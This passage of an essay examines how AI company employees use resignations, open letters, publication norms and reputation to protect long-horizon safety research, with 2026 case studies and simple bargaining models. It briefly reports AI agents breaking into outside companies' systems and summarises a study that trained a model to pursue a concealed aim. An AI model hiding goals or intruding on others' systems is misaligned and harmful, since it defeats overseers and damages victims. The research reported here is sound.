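- In early October, Robinson's resignation became public. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra.
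- On 30 November, Amodei revealed the delay at Anthropic.

Coxon cannot have caused the pauses in July and August. Nolan attributes the summer's pauses partly to the July letter from AI company employees, so pressure from staff who had kept their jobs may have contributed. The September pause began twelve days after Coxon's posts, but it had a separate, obvious cause.

Resignations without a security incident had much weaker effects. Companies did not pause training after Leike left in 2024, or after Sharma and Hitzig left in February 2026. They did pause in the summer of 2026, after their models had broken into other people's systems and before Coxon had said anything in public. These cases are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that executives stop training when they lose control of a model, and seldom because a researcher leaves.

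The incidents also help explain why Coxon was so widely heard. Forlini thinks OpenAI's attack on the AI company Hugging Face gave people a concrete example of what could go wrong. Amodei's September essay opened with the same attack and the prospect of AI improving itself, which was Coxon's other main worry. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay could easily have had the same causes, and the four days between them were not long to write a detailed policy proposal. The resignation may still have affected when Amodei published the essay, or how strongly he put his case.

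Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and set out his reasons in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", and that this no longer worked for such capable systems. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where several layers of backup prevent one mistake from causing a disaster.

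Robinson was more specific than Coxon about what companies should do. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The company had strong reasons to do all this regardless of Robinson, and it shelved the Astra launch because the model had failed its own safety tests. These measures would not necessarily help researchers whose results are years away. After a security incident, executives can respond to almost every public criticism by spending more on the systems they already have.

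### Whether the work can continue elsewhere

*Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the AI and copyright law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, raised the usual objection to Coxon's resignation. It asked whether it would have been better for everyone if he had stayed to help with Anthropic's safety problems, unless the company was ignoring him completely.

The objection is weak in Coxon's case. He was a capabilities researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, so no long-horizon safety project lost its leader when he left. His complaint was about a race between companies, which he could not have ended from inside one of them. Many of his colleagues already shared his view. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic employees wrote in an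 internal chat that he had only made public what they had all been saying.

The objection is much stronger against someone in Leike's position, who had a team to defend. The best reply is that eleven days after his critical posts, he announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue the same mission. His new team would take up his old team's work on supervising more capable models.

The work continued, including the Superalignment team's plan to test its methods on deliberately misaligned models. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study, had many co-authors, including Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had also left OpenAI. Some of the researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, and four other teams tried to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, failed.

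OpenAI could read the results for free, so which company pays for such research matters less than it would for a product. But the fourth team's failure shows why it still matters where researchers work. People looking for a hidden aim in an unreleased OpenAI model need access to that model, which OpenAI gives mainly to its own staff. A company that loses its safety researchers can still learn their methods from a paper, if it keeps someone who can apply them and persuade executives to wait for the results.

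The gain to the field is also smaller than a list of Leike's later papers might suggest, because Anthropic might have hired other people for the same work and given them the same compute if he had stayed at OpenAI. His move helped most if he used that compute better than they would have, or persuaded Anthropic to provide more of it. That seems quite likely given how little his old team reportedly received, but Anthropic does not publish the figures needed to check.

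Leike could move to Anthropic because its founders had left OpenAI to start it in 2021, after the disputes that led Amodei to distrust Altman. They did not campaign publicly against OpenAI, and because they left as a group, they could resume working together almost at once. Their quiet departure probably did more for long-horizon safety research than any of the public resignations, because it created another large employer that wanted to fund that research.

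Anthropic's founding may also have helped researchers who stayed at OpenAI. In the first bargaining example, the team got compute worth $60 million a year because a rival had made it an offer. Without a rival, an even split would give the team $45 million, so founding the rival is worth $15 million a year to a team that never moves. If the rival's offer matters only as an exit, the team gets $45 million with or without the rival. The Superalignment team's experience is discouraging under either assumption, since Anthropic had existed for more than two years when OpenAI made its compute pledge.

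The founders' exit also had drawbacks. OpenAI lost some of the people who had argued hardest for safety within it, and gained a competitor that gave it another reason to hurry. Anthropic has since come under the same commercial pressure, and Coxon complained that its staff understood the dangers and raced anyway. Researchers also don't always stay where they take their work. Schulman left Anthropic for a new company after about six months.

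Researchers can more easily continue their work after resigning if it doesn't need much computing power. After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo set up a small nonprofit and kept forecasting how AI might develop, which didn't require a large supply of chips. He told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI and that he regretted not leaving sooner. A team that needs thousands of chips and access to the newest models has far fewer places to go, and most of those are also competing to build more advanced AI.

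## Whether staff acting together can win research budgets

A safety team that depends on its employer's chips could stay at the company and ask colleagues on other teams to back its demands. Executives can replace one researcher more easily than several hundred. Four large cases since 2018 show how staff at AI companies have used their numbers. Two concerned military contracts, one the firing of a chief executive, and one the pace of AI development.

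The results only partly support the idea that staff win when they demand a yes-or-no decision. The idea that they lose when they ask for a share of the budget is hard to test, because they have hardly ever asked for one.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 Google was helping the US military use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven, a programme that informed the choice of targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it, and several resigned. Google's managers resisted at first but later decided not to renew the contract, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. They also published AI principles that promised Google would not develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

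Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that those principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract the same year. Google might not have won the contract, but few petitions have made a company give up a chance at so much money.

The pledge lasted almost seven years. In February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance, in an update that Demis Hassabis co-wrote. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about a thousand had signed by early May. Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

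Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees across the industry. She also said that Google had learned from the protest. It shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder.

Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms by May. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products.

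Some Pentagon officials still remembered Maven after the pledge had ended. Turner quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that they were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract under staff pressure eight years earlier, and they worried it might do so again. A safety team would benefit if the executives who set its budget remembered a similar experience, but those executives would first have to suffer for cutting a safety budget.

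### The revolt that restored Altman

OpenAI's staff made a much stronger threat in November 2023, after the board fired Sam Altman. They signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* reported on 20 November that Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, had also signed.

Their threat was credible because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave. The signers could have kept working with much the same colleagues, while the board would have been left running a company with few employees. Fortune (2023) concluded that the danger of a brain drain ended the dispute. Altman was back within days, and three years later he still runs OpenAI.

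The Superalignment team's access to compute then got worse, according to five of Kahn's sources, though another said the problem was older. The staff had threatened to leave over who ran the company, and their success confirmed Altman's control over how it divided its chips. Sutskever, the only team member with enough standing to argue for its share, also lost his position, even though he had signed the letter.

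The threat to follow Altman to Microsoft was strong because it came from across the workforce. The Superalignment team had only about 25 members. Most of the staff who were ready to leave with Altman worked on other things and had no comparable reason to leave over a safety team's compute.

The revolt may even have weakened later threats on behalf of safety research. Executives could previously only guess whom the staff would support if Altman fell out with people worried about safety, but the revolt gave them good reason to think that most would support him.

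In an earlier example, a safety team got compute worth $57.5 million because its departure would have made each of 100 capabilities researchers 3 percentage points more likely to quit. If executives now put that added risk at 1 point, the company's expected loss falls from $85 million to $45 million, and the team gets $37.5 million. The team gets less because executives expect fewer colleagues to follow it, even though its members are as hard to replace as before.

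### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models. Employees of two competitors, Google and OpenAI, responded with an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They called on the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes the letter.

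By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter, some of them anonymously. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) compares these numbers with a workforce of nearly 200,000 at Google's parent company and fewer than 10,000 at OpenAI. The signatories were less than 0.1% of the parent company's workforce and a little over 0.4% of OpenAI's. The total had reached nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026), and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* puts it at nearly a thousand.

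This demand was as clear as the one over Maven, and it mostly failed. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, and Google signed one two months later. OpenAI said its contract protected the same limits Anthropic had insisted on, but Turner notes that some analysts found wide loopholes in it.

The staff may have won concessions from OpenAI. Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. Google gave no such guarantee and agreed to adjust its safety filters if the government asked. But customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the time, so OpenAI's apology cannot be credited to employees alone.

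Neither company lost many people. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy. At Google, Turner resigned, and so did Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she left in October, about six months after the deal, and had used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced it. (Turner says that Google never announced the deal internally.)

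Turner had expected signatures to achieve little because he thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit. In his view, AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. Suppose a thousand employees sign a letter, each is 1 percentage point more likely to quit if executives ignore it, and each departure costs the company $2 million. Ignoring the letter then has an expected cost of $20 million. A single scientist whose departure would cost $1 billion would create the same expected cost by becoming 2 percentage points more likely to quit.

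So Turner focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner posted about the Pentagon's demands in a DeepMind discussion channel and wrote privately to the colleagues who reacted with a heart. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed a petition asking Dean to act.

Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, which added to some officials' doubts about Google. But Turner doesn't think Dean ever threatened to resign over Google's own deal. Dean left in August, after Google had signed, and no public evidence connects the departure to the deal. So nobody knows whether one indispensable person could have stopped the deal.

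Anthropic did hold out, but its own chief executive had drawn the limits. Its employees did not have to force them on him.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into outside companies, employees of several AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked only that the US government back international work on the tools and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI that builds AI.

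The signers made no requests of their employers, including for safety staff or compute, and did not call for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they wanted the option of a pause later, with a third party to support it, but did not want a pause now.

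This made the statement easy for companies to support. Dario Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's employees were asking the government for something their chief executive also wanted.

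Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 signers by 2 August. An earlier count, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, shows how they were spread among the three largest groups:

| Company | Signers | Employees listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are far higher than the early ones for "We Will Not Be Divided", although the Google figures are not comparable because Axios counted the whole parent company. Signing was also much less risky for an employee because the chief executive had signed the same statement.

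The organisers seem to have chosen the wording to attract as many people as possible. thezvi praised them for writing "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop", and for leaving out the full extent of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the wording was "softpedaling". He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. thezvi agreed with that sentence but thought the word "stop" would have lost the organisers a lot of signatures.

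One of thezvi's readers argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on the employees' own managers, as in 2023, and doubted that this letter would change US policy. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that credible public statements make it politically easier for officials to act. If the second reader is right, the letter could eventually do more for safety than a larger research budget at one company. But the letter still left each company free to divide its chips as it liked.

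OpenAI's endorsement did little to restrict it. By early September, it had split up the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. OpenAI gave that responsibility to senior people inside the teams that release products, but did not name them. The same article credits OpenAI with slowing its training in August, which OpenAI attributed to evidence about its models' hacking abilities and to rapid progress in its research.

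### Why clear demands sometimes fail

Taken together, the four cases suggest that a clear demand helps, but that the price of agreeing to it matters more.

| Action | Who joined | Cost to the company of refusing | Cost of agreeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | Thousands | Resignations and a long public dispute | One contract, then a $10 billion bid | Google left Maven, and its weapons pledge lasted almost seven years |
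| OpenAI revolt | OpenAI staff, including Sutskever | Losing much of the workforce to Microsoft | Board members' seats | Altman returned and is still in charge |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | Nearly 1,000 | A few resignations | Conflict with the Pentagon | Both companies signed deals, and OpenAI promised changes |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | More than 1,300 | None, as staff demanded nothing | None | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

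A DeepMind researcher involved in a 2026 union campaign gave much the same explanation in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The researcher says that staff leverage has never been very direct, and that employees point out a problem and try to make a controversial project more trouble than it is worth.

A company can also satisfy a clear demand with a small concession. In spring 2026 OpenAI employees objected to the company's links with Leading the Future, a political fund to which Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million. They raised the matter at a tense meeting in May, and on 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the fund. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) presents this as a victory for the staff. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the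 Future* reports that one of the fund's own operatives had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say". The employees got a statement, which was easier to obtain than a change in who influenced the fund.

By this reasoning, staff who demand compute start from a weak position. Even on a modest reading of OpenAI's 2023 pledge, keeping it would have cost the company roughly $100 million in revenue every year, while by refusing it might lose only one small team.

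### Why staff have not petitioned for compute

AI company staff are not publicly known to have collectively demanded compute or headcount for safety. They may have done so privately, but their best-known public campaigns had other aims. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for protection from retaliation for warning about risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

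The DeepMind union campaign is the most striking example, because its members were trying to build an organisation that could bargain for years, yet their demands did not include a budget for safety research. In a vote of DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union, 98% backed a bid for recognition, which would cover about 1,000 staff in London. They wanted Google to restore its weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. They also planned "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on products such as Gemini.

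One OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote separately that recent events showed a need to dedicate more resources to alignment than people had thought. But this was a personal comment, and the signers did not include it in their joint request. thezvi believes that all the companies are "massively underinvesting" in alignment.

One likely reason is that people who agree on the principle disagree about the amount. Suppose 100 researchers all think that safety research should get more compute. Forty would give it 5% of the company's total, 35 would give it 10%, and 25 would give it 20%. If nobody will sign a letter for more than they think right, all 100 would sign for 5%, 60 for 10%, and 25 for 20%.

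If the chance that executives agree equals the share who sign, the expected gain is 5% of the compute from the first letter, 6% from the second and 5% from the third. The organisers do best by demanding 10%, although they lose two-fifths of their supporters. They could keep everyone by asking for "more resources for safety", but executives could then meet the demand with product filters and monitoring. "Pacing the Frontier" got its signatures through a similar compromise over wording.

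Colleagues also have more to lose from a budget demand. A capabilities researcher who signed the Maven petition gave up nothing at work, but one who signs for a larger safety budget may be asking for fewer chips for their own projects next quarter. Each researcher can also hope that others will sign and risk annoying a manager, since safety research would benefit just as much.

Staff must also know about a decision before they can protest it. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many Google employees had not heard of the Pentagon deal because Google never clearly told them about it. Compute budgets are even harder to follow from outside a team. The public learned how little compute the Superalignment team had received only after OpenAI disbanded it.

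When budget cuts become visible, the people affected tend to leave separately. The Irish Times reported in February 2026, citing ten current and former employees, that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. A vice-president of research was among the senior staff who left over the change. There is no sign that the ten employees made a joint demand before people began to leave.

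While trying to stop Google's Pentagon deal, Turner used his holidays to draft 25 pages of contract terms and rules for supervising them. He proposed that a review body under Google's chief scientist examine contracts. The cloud division, which sells to the military, would have two of the body's seven seats, and the body could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Executives could overrule it, but all AI employees would learn of this from a yearly report. Turner also included some terms that he expected to concede in negotiation.

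Experts in military and surveillance law commented on the draft, and one thought it "actually pretty good". On 1 April Turner sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Their subordinates seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Google signed the deal before the end of April, and Turner never received an evaluation.

When staff petition against a contract, managers can only keep it or drop it, and everyone can see which they have done. With a technical proposal, managers have a respectable reason to delay. Executives could delay a demand for compute in the same way, because they could reasonably ask which chips the team needed, for which experiments, and what other projects would lose. Answering those questions might take until the next quarterly budget was due.

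Employees could start with a simpler demand, that the company publish each quarter the share of its compute that goes to long-horizon safety research. Researchers who disagree about the right share could all sign, capabilities teams would lose no chips, and anyone could check whether the company had complied. If the share later fell, staff would find out while the safety team still existed and would have a specific cut to oppose. Executives might object that competitors could learn from the figure, but one percentage would reveal far less than the figures OpenAI published in September.

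## How reputation, publication and internal norms protect research

A researcher's reputation can also protect their work, even if they never threaten or petition anyone. An executive thinking of cutting a well-known scientist's project has to consider that rivals have read the scientist's papers and would probably offer the scientist a job. If the executive leaves the project alone, the scientist may never learn that it was at risk.

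### From published papers to outside offers

Rivals have trouble judging a researcher who hasn't published. Suppose one researcher in four is exceptional and would be worth $5 million a year to a rival, while the others would be worth $1 million. A rival that can't tell them apart will offer no more than the average, $2 million. Once papers show who is exceptional, it will offer those researchers up to $5 million. If they split the gain from a deal evenly with their employer, as in Nash's bargaining solution, the rival's extra $3 million gets them $1.5 million more a year even if they stay, and they can ask for it in chips. The other researchers lose, because rivals now offer them only $1 million.

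An employer can therefore save money by restricting publication, even if the papers contain no secrets. The saving is limited because researchers also learn about one another by working together, and those who move can tell their new employer which former colleagues to hire. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) reports that people at leading AI companies, when asked about secrecy, tended to say that it made no difference, because staff move so often that the companies might as well publish. Young researchers have worked with fewer people, so they need published papers most.

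A famous paper may protect its authors better than their project. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors, two of whom, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared a Nobel prize for the work. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 13 of the 29 have since left. According to the Financial Times, DeepMind also reassigned most of the authors in the year before July 2026, some to Gemini and others to subjects such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion. DeepMind may have had good reasons to move them, since AlphaFold had largely achieved its aim. The authors' fame helped them find other jobs, but it didn't keep the team together.

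### Lower pay in return for freedom or a mission

Companies also benefit from letting researchers publish, because many scientists will accept lower pay in return. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the several job offers that each biologist in his study had received after a postdoctoral post. He found that employers who let scientists publish offered about 25% less pay.

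Stern had to compare offers made to the same person because better scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Suppose an excellent biologist can earn $120,000 without the right to publish or $90,000 with it, and a weaker one can earn $80,000 or $60,000. If the excellent biologist takes the job with publishing rights and the weaker one takes the job without them, the one who can publish earns $10,000 more. Someone who compared only those two salaries would conclude that freedom came with higher pay, although either scientist would have to give up a quarter of their salary to get it. Stern's result held when he left out university jobs, so it doesn't just reflect lower academic pay.

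Stern also considered that employers might pay more to scientists who publish, because these scientists keep up with outside research and may bring back useful ideas. The lower pay suggests that scientists' preference for open research outweighed this effect. But the study covers biologists in the 1990s. A quarter of an AI researcher's pay can be hundreds of thousands of dollars, and AI researchers may be less willing to give up that much.

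The programmers who took pay cuts to join OpenAI in its early years did so for something harder to check than permission to publish. A biologist finds out fairly soon whether an employer allows papers, but these recruits learned only years later that OpenAI would not remain a pure nonprofit. thezvi suggests that Altman may have spoken frankly about the dangers of AI for as long as he did because he needed to keep such idealistic employees. If so, their beliefs did influence the company for a time, though the effect on what Altman said is clearer than the effect on how the company divided its chips.

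Anthropic seems to benefit similarly. Fortune reported in August 2025 that Dario Amodei said his employees were refusing $100 million offers from Meta. Their loyalty is hard to measure, because they also owned shares in a company whose value has since risen many times over, and some who stayed for the mission may have ended up richer than if they had left.

The money that a company saves in this way can pay for research. Suppose it employs 200 researchers who could each earn $1 million elsewhere but accept 10% less because the company takes safety seriously. The company saves $20 million a year and can spend up to that amount on safety research without losing money overall. If only half of the researchers would notice a cut to that research, the cut would put only $10 million of the saving at risk. Executives who weighed only that risk against the cost of the research would then keep a programme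 that cost $8 million and cancel one that cost $15 million. So recruits who accept lower pay for a mission help protect slow research only if they keep checking that the company still does it.

### Customs that help slow research

Researchers who choose their own topics can start a slow project without first persuading a manager that it will be worthwhile. The right to publish lets them build a reputation from the results. Staff who can disagree openly with executives can object to a cut before it takes effect. And if executives defer to respected senior scientists on how to allocate compute, one such scientist can keep providing a project with compute through years without results.

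None of these customs binds the company. They work because an executive who breaks one has to explain the decision to people who might leave. The right to publish is the easiest to monitor, since researchers know when a manager has blocked their paper. By contrast, the Superalignment team could not establish how much compute OpenAI owed it.

Deference to senior scientists is fragile because it depends on who holds the senior jobs. Ilya Sutskever's team at OpenAI reportedly had more trouble getting compute after he lost his position. Google DeepMind has now lost two scientists of similar standing. On 5 August 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Minutes later, news broke that Jeff Dean was leaving Google.

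Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over DeepMind's operations and now reports directly to Google's chief executive. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for DeepMind. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an engineer who called this a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" of DeepMind losing its independence. Another engineer said Google usually reorganises and reallocates compute when something underperforms. Google disputes that power is shifting away from DeepMind's London office and says the lab will keep its research autonomy while Hassabis concentrates on science and long-term strategy.

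DeepMind's safety team had worked for years under Hassabis, a founder who called safety part of the mission. Researchers who relied on his support now have to win Kavukcuoglu's, though he may value slow research as much as Hassabis did. A chairman can recommend a long-term project, but support from the person who runs the lab is more useful to its researchers.

### Open disagreement at Anthropic and OpenAI

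Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks tested the custom of open dissent in September 2026, when they publicly agreed with much of Jacob Coxon's warning while still working for Anthropic. Marks stressed that he was speaking for himself, and wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", Nolan reports. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but believed the company was "trying its best", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

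The two researchers took some risk, because Anthropic was preparing its stock listing and few companies would welcome such warnings from senior employees at that point. But both were well known and could easily have found other jobs, so their example doesn't show that a junior colleague could safely have written the same things.

Their chief executive also held similar views. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers used the time to advance alignment (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to*, 2026). An employee who publicly accused Anthropic of denying a safety project the chips it needed would test the company's tolerance more severely. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the company's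 safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

Hubinger and Marks did not ask for more resources, but Hubinger's statement could help researchers who do. It makes it harder for Anthropic to claim that it has nearly solved alignment. If the company later cut its long-horizon research, journalists could quote its own head of alignment science on how much work remained.

Staff have less protection when they share information with outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying an internal investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) quotes the company calling this a "significant breach of trust". The researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs.

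Both sides could be right, because someone whose job is to work with outside evaluators can still tell them something the rules forbid. But if colleagues can't tell where the limit is, they will probably share less than the rules allow. Hubinger and Marks offered opinions, which a company can tolerate with little harm to itself. Outsiders who want to know whether a company is neglecting slow research need figures on its staff and chips, and employees may be afraid to share those figures.

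### Tighter rules on publication

DeepMind attracted many researchers by promising them freedom from commercial work. Sifted quotes a description of the company's early premise: "you'd only be researching, it wouldn't be about making money." In 2022, DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, more than Microsoft or Stanford.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made publishing harder. Its account drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals before they could publish, and had to wait six months to release some papers on generative AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* quotes one who told the newspaper that being unable to publish was a "career killer". *Google's DeepMind slows research publications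 to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that DeepMind said it still supported publication and had to balance research with its commercial interests.

Some of the restrictions affected subjects close to safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily adds that managers blocked some papers on flaws in other companies' systems to avoid appearing hostile. The complaints came from DeepMind researchers in general, and its safety team may have had more freedom. But safety researchers often have to show that a model behaves badly, so a rule against embarrassing results would affect them more than most researchers.

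OpenAI faces a similar accusation about its economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing unwelcome findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this, including Tom Cunningham, who went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Landymore's *Closed Book* notes that WIRED had four sources.

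OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist. That expansion doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can do more research and publish less of what it finds. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Miles Brundage, the former head of policy research, also said when he left in October 2024 that he had difficulty publishing. Daniel Kokotajlo had complained two months earlier of a chilling effect on publishing research about AGI risk, so the problem probably went beyond the economists.

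DeepMind has become less successful at attracting and keeping researchers since it tightened its publication rules. Nolan cites figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. In the spring of 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it hired only two for every one who left. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 for each departure, and OpenAI hired 5.7. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter rules, and the firm suggests the rules may have weakened DeepMind's appeal.

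The rules were only one of many possible causes. Current and former employees told Nolan that rivals paid more, that morale was low, and that people wanted shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and OpenAI was also accused of restricting research. If they had left mainly for the freedom to publish, more would presumably have gone to universities or companies that publish freely.

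Competition between these companies may explain why staff have not forced them to relax the rules. If only DeepMind restricts publication, a researcher who values the freedom to publish at $250,000 a year can regain it by moving to a rival, so DeepMind has to pay about that much more to keep them. If every rival restricts publication too, the researcher can't regain that freedom by moving, so DeepMind doesn't have to pay the extra money. Hassabis told Albergotti in January 2026 that commercial pressure meant companies couldn't share some work as openly, which he called a shame but understandable.

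The restrictions may take years to weaken researchers' bargaining power. Jumper and Dean made their names while Google still published freely, and new rules can't take away their reputations. A researcher who joined in 2025 may do equally good work that rivals never see. As the older researchers retire or move, fewer of those who remain will be well enough known to make executives hesitate to cut their projects.

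### What sustained research freedom at Bell Labs

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had many of the same customs for decades. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947, and some worked on questions with no obvious connection to telephones. In the 1960s, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson used an antenna that Bell Labs had built for satellite communication to study radio waves from space. They found radiation left over from the early universe and won a Nobel Prize for it.

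AT&T could afford this because it had a near-monopoly on American telephone service. Regulators let it charge customers enough to cover its costs, including research, and no competitor could undercut it by skipping research. The telephone network also needed equipment that would last for decades, which made slow research more valuable. And AT&T had less to gain from secrecy than most companies, because a 1956 antitrust settlement required it to license its existing patents to other firms, mostly for free.

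The monopoly ended in 1984, when another antitrust settlement broke up AT&T. The labs' later owners had to compete for customers and could no longer rely on telephone bills to pay for research. Most of Bell Labs went to the equipment maker Lucent in 1996, and in 2008 Lucent's successor, Alcatel-Lucent, withdrew from basic physics research. Bell Labs' scientists had won several Nobel prizes in physics by then, but their reputation did not protect the research once it lost its funding.

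DeepMind's freedom also depended on profits from Google's search business, which paid for its research much as telephone bills had paid for Bell Labs. Albergotti writes that for years after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab faced no pressure to contribute to Google's earnings. ChatGPT threatened the search business in late 2022, and Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab the following year. ITdaily reports that teams building Gemini products now have better access to resources than research teams.

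Bell Labs kept some basic physics for 24 years after AT&T's break-up, while reports of DeepMind's stricter publication rules appeared less than two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The two changes aren't equivalent, since DeepMind restricted publication without giving up research. But AI companies compete over products that change every few months, so they probably can't keep an old practice for as long once it becomes expensive.

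The comparison is discouraging for long-horizon safety research at companies without a protected source of income. If freedom at Bell Labs depended on a monopoly, safety researchers would need some other protection for theirs, such as a budget that competitive pressure can't easily reduce. Reminding executives how much researchers value that freedom wouldn't be enough to preserve it.

### Whether reputation favours quick results

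Even where researchers can publish freely, reputation may protect short projects better than the long ones that need it more. A researcher who tests current models can publish several papers a year and quickly become well known. A three-year project may produce no papers until the end, so any reputation the researcher gains from it would come too late to help it survive twelve quarterly budgets.

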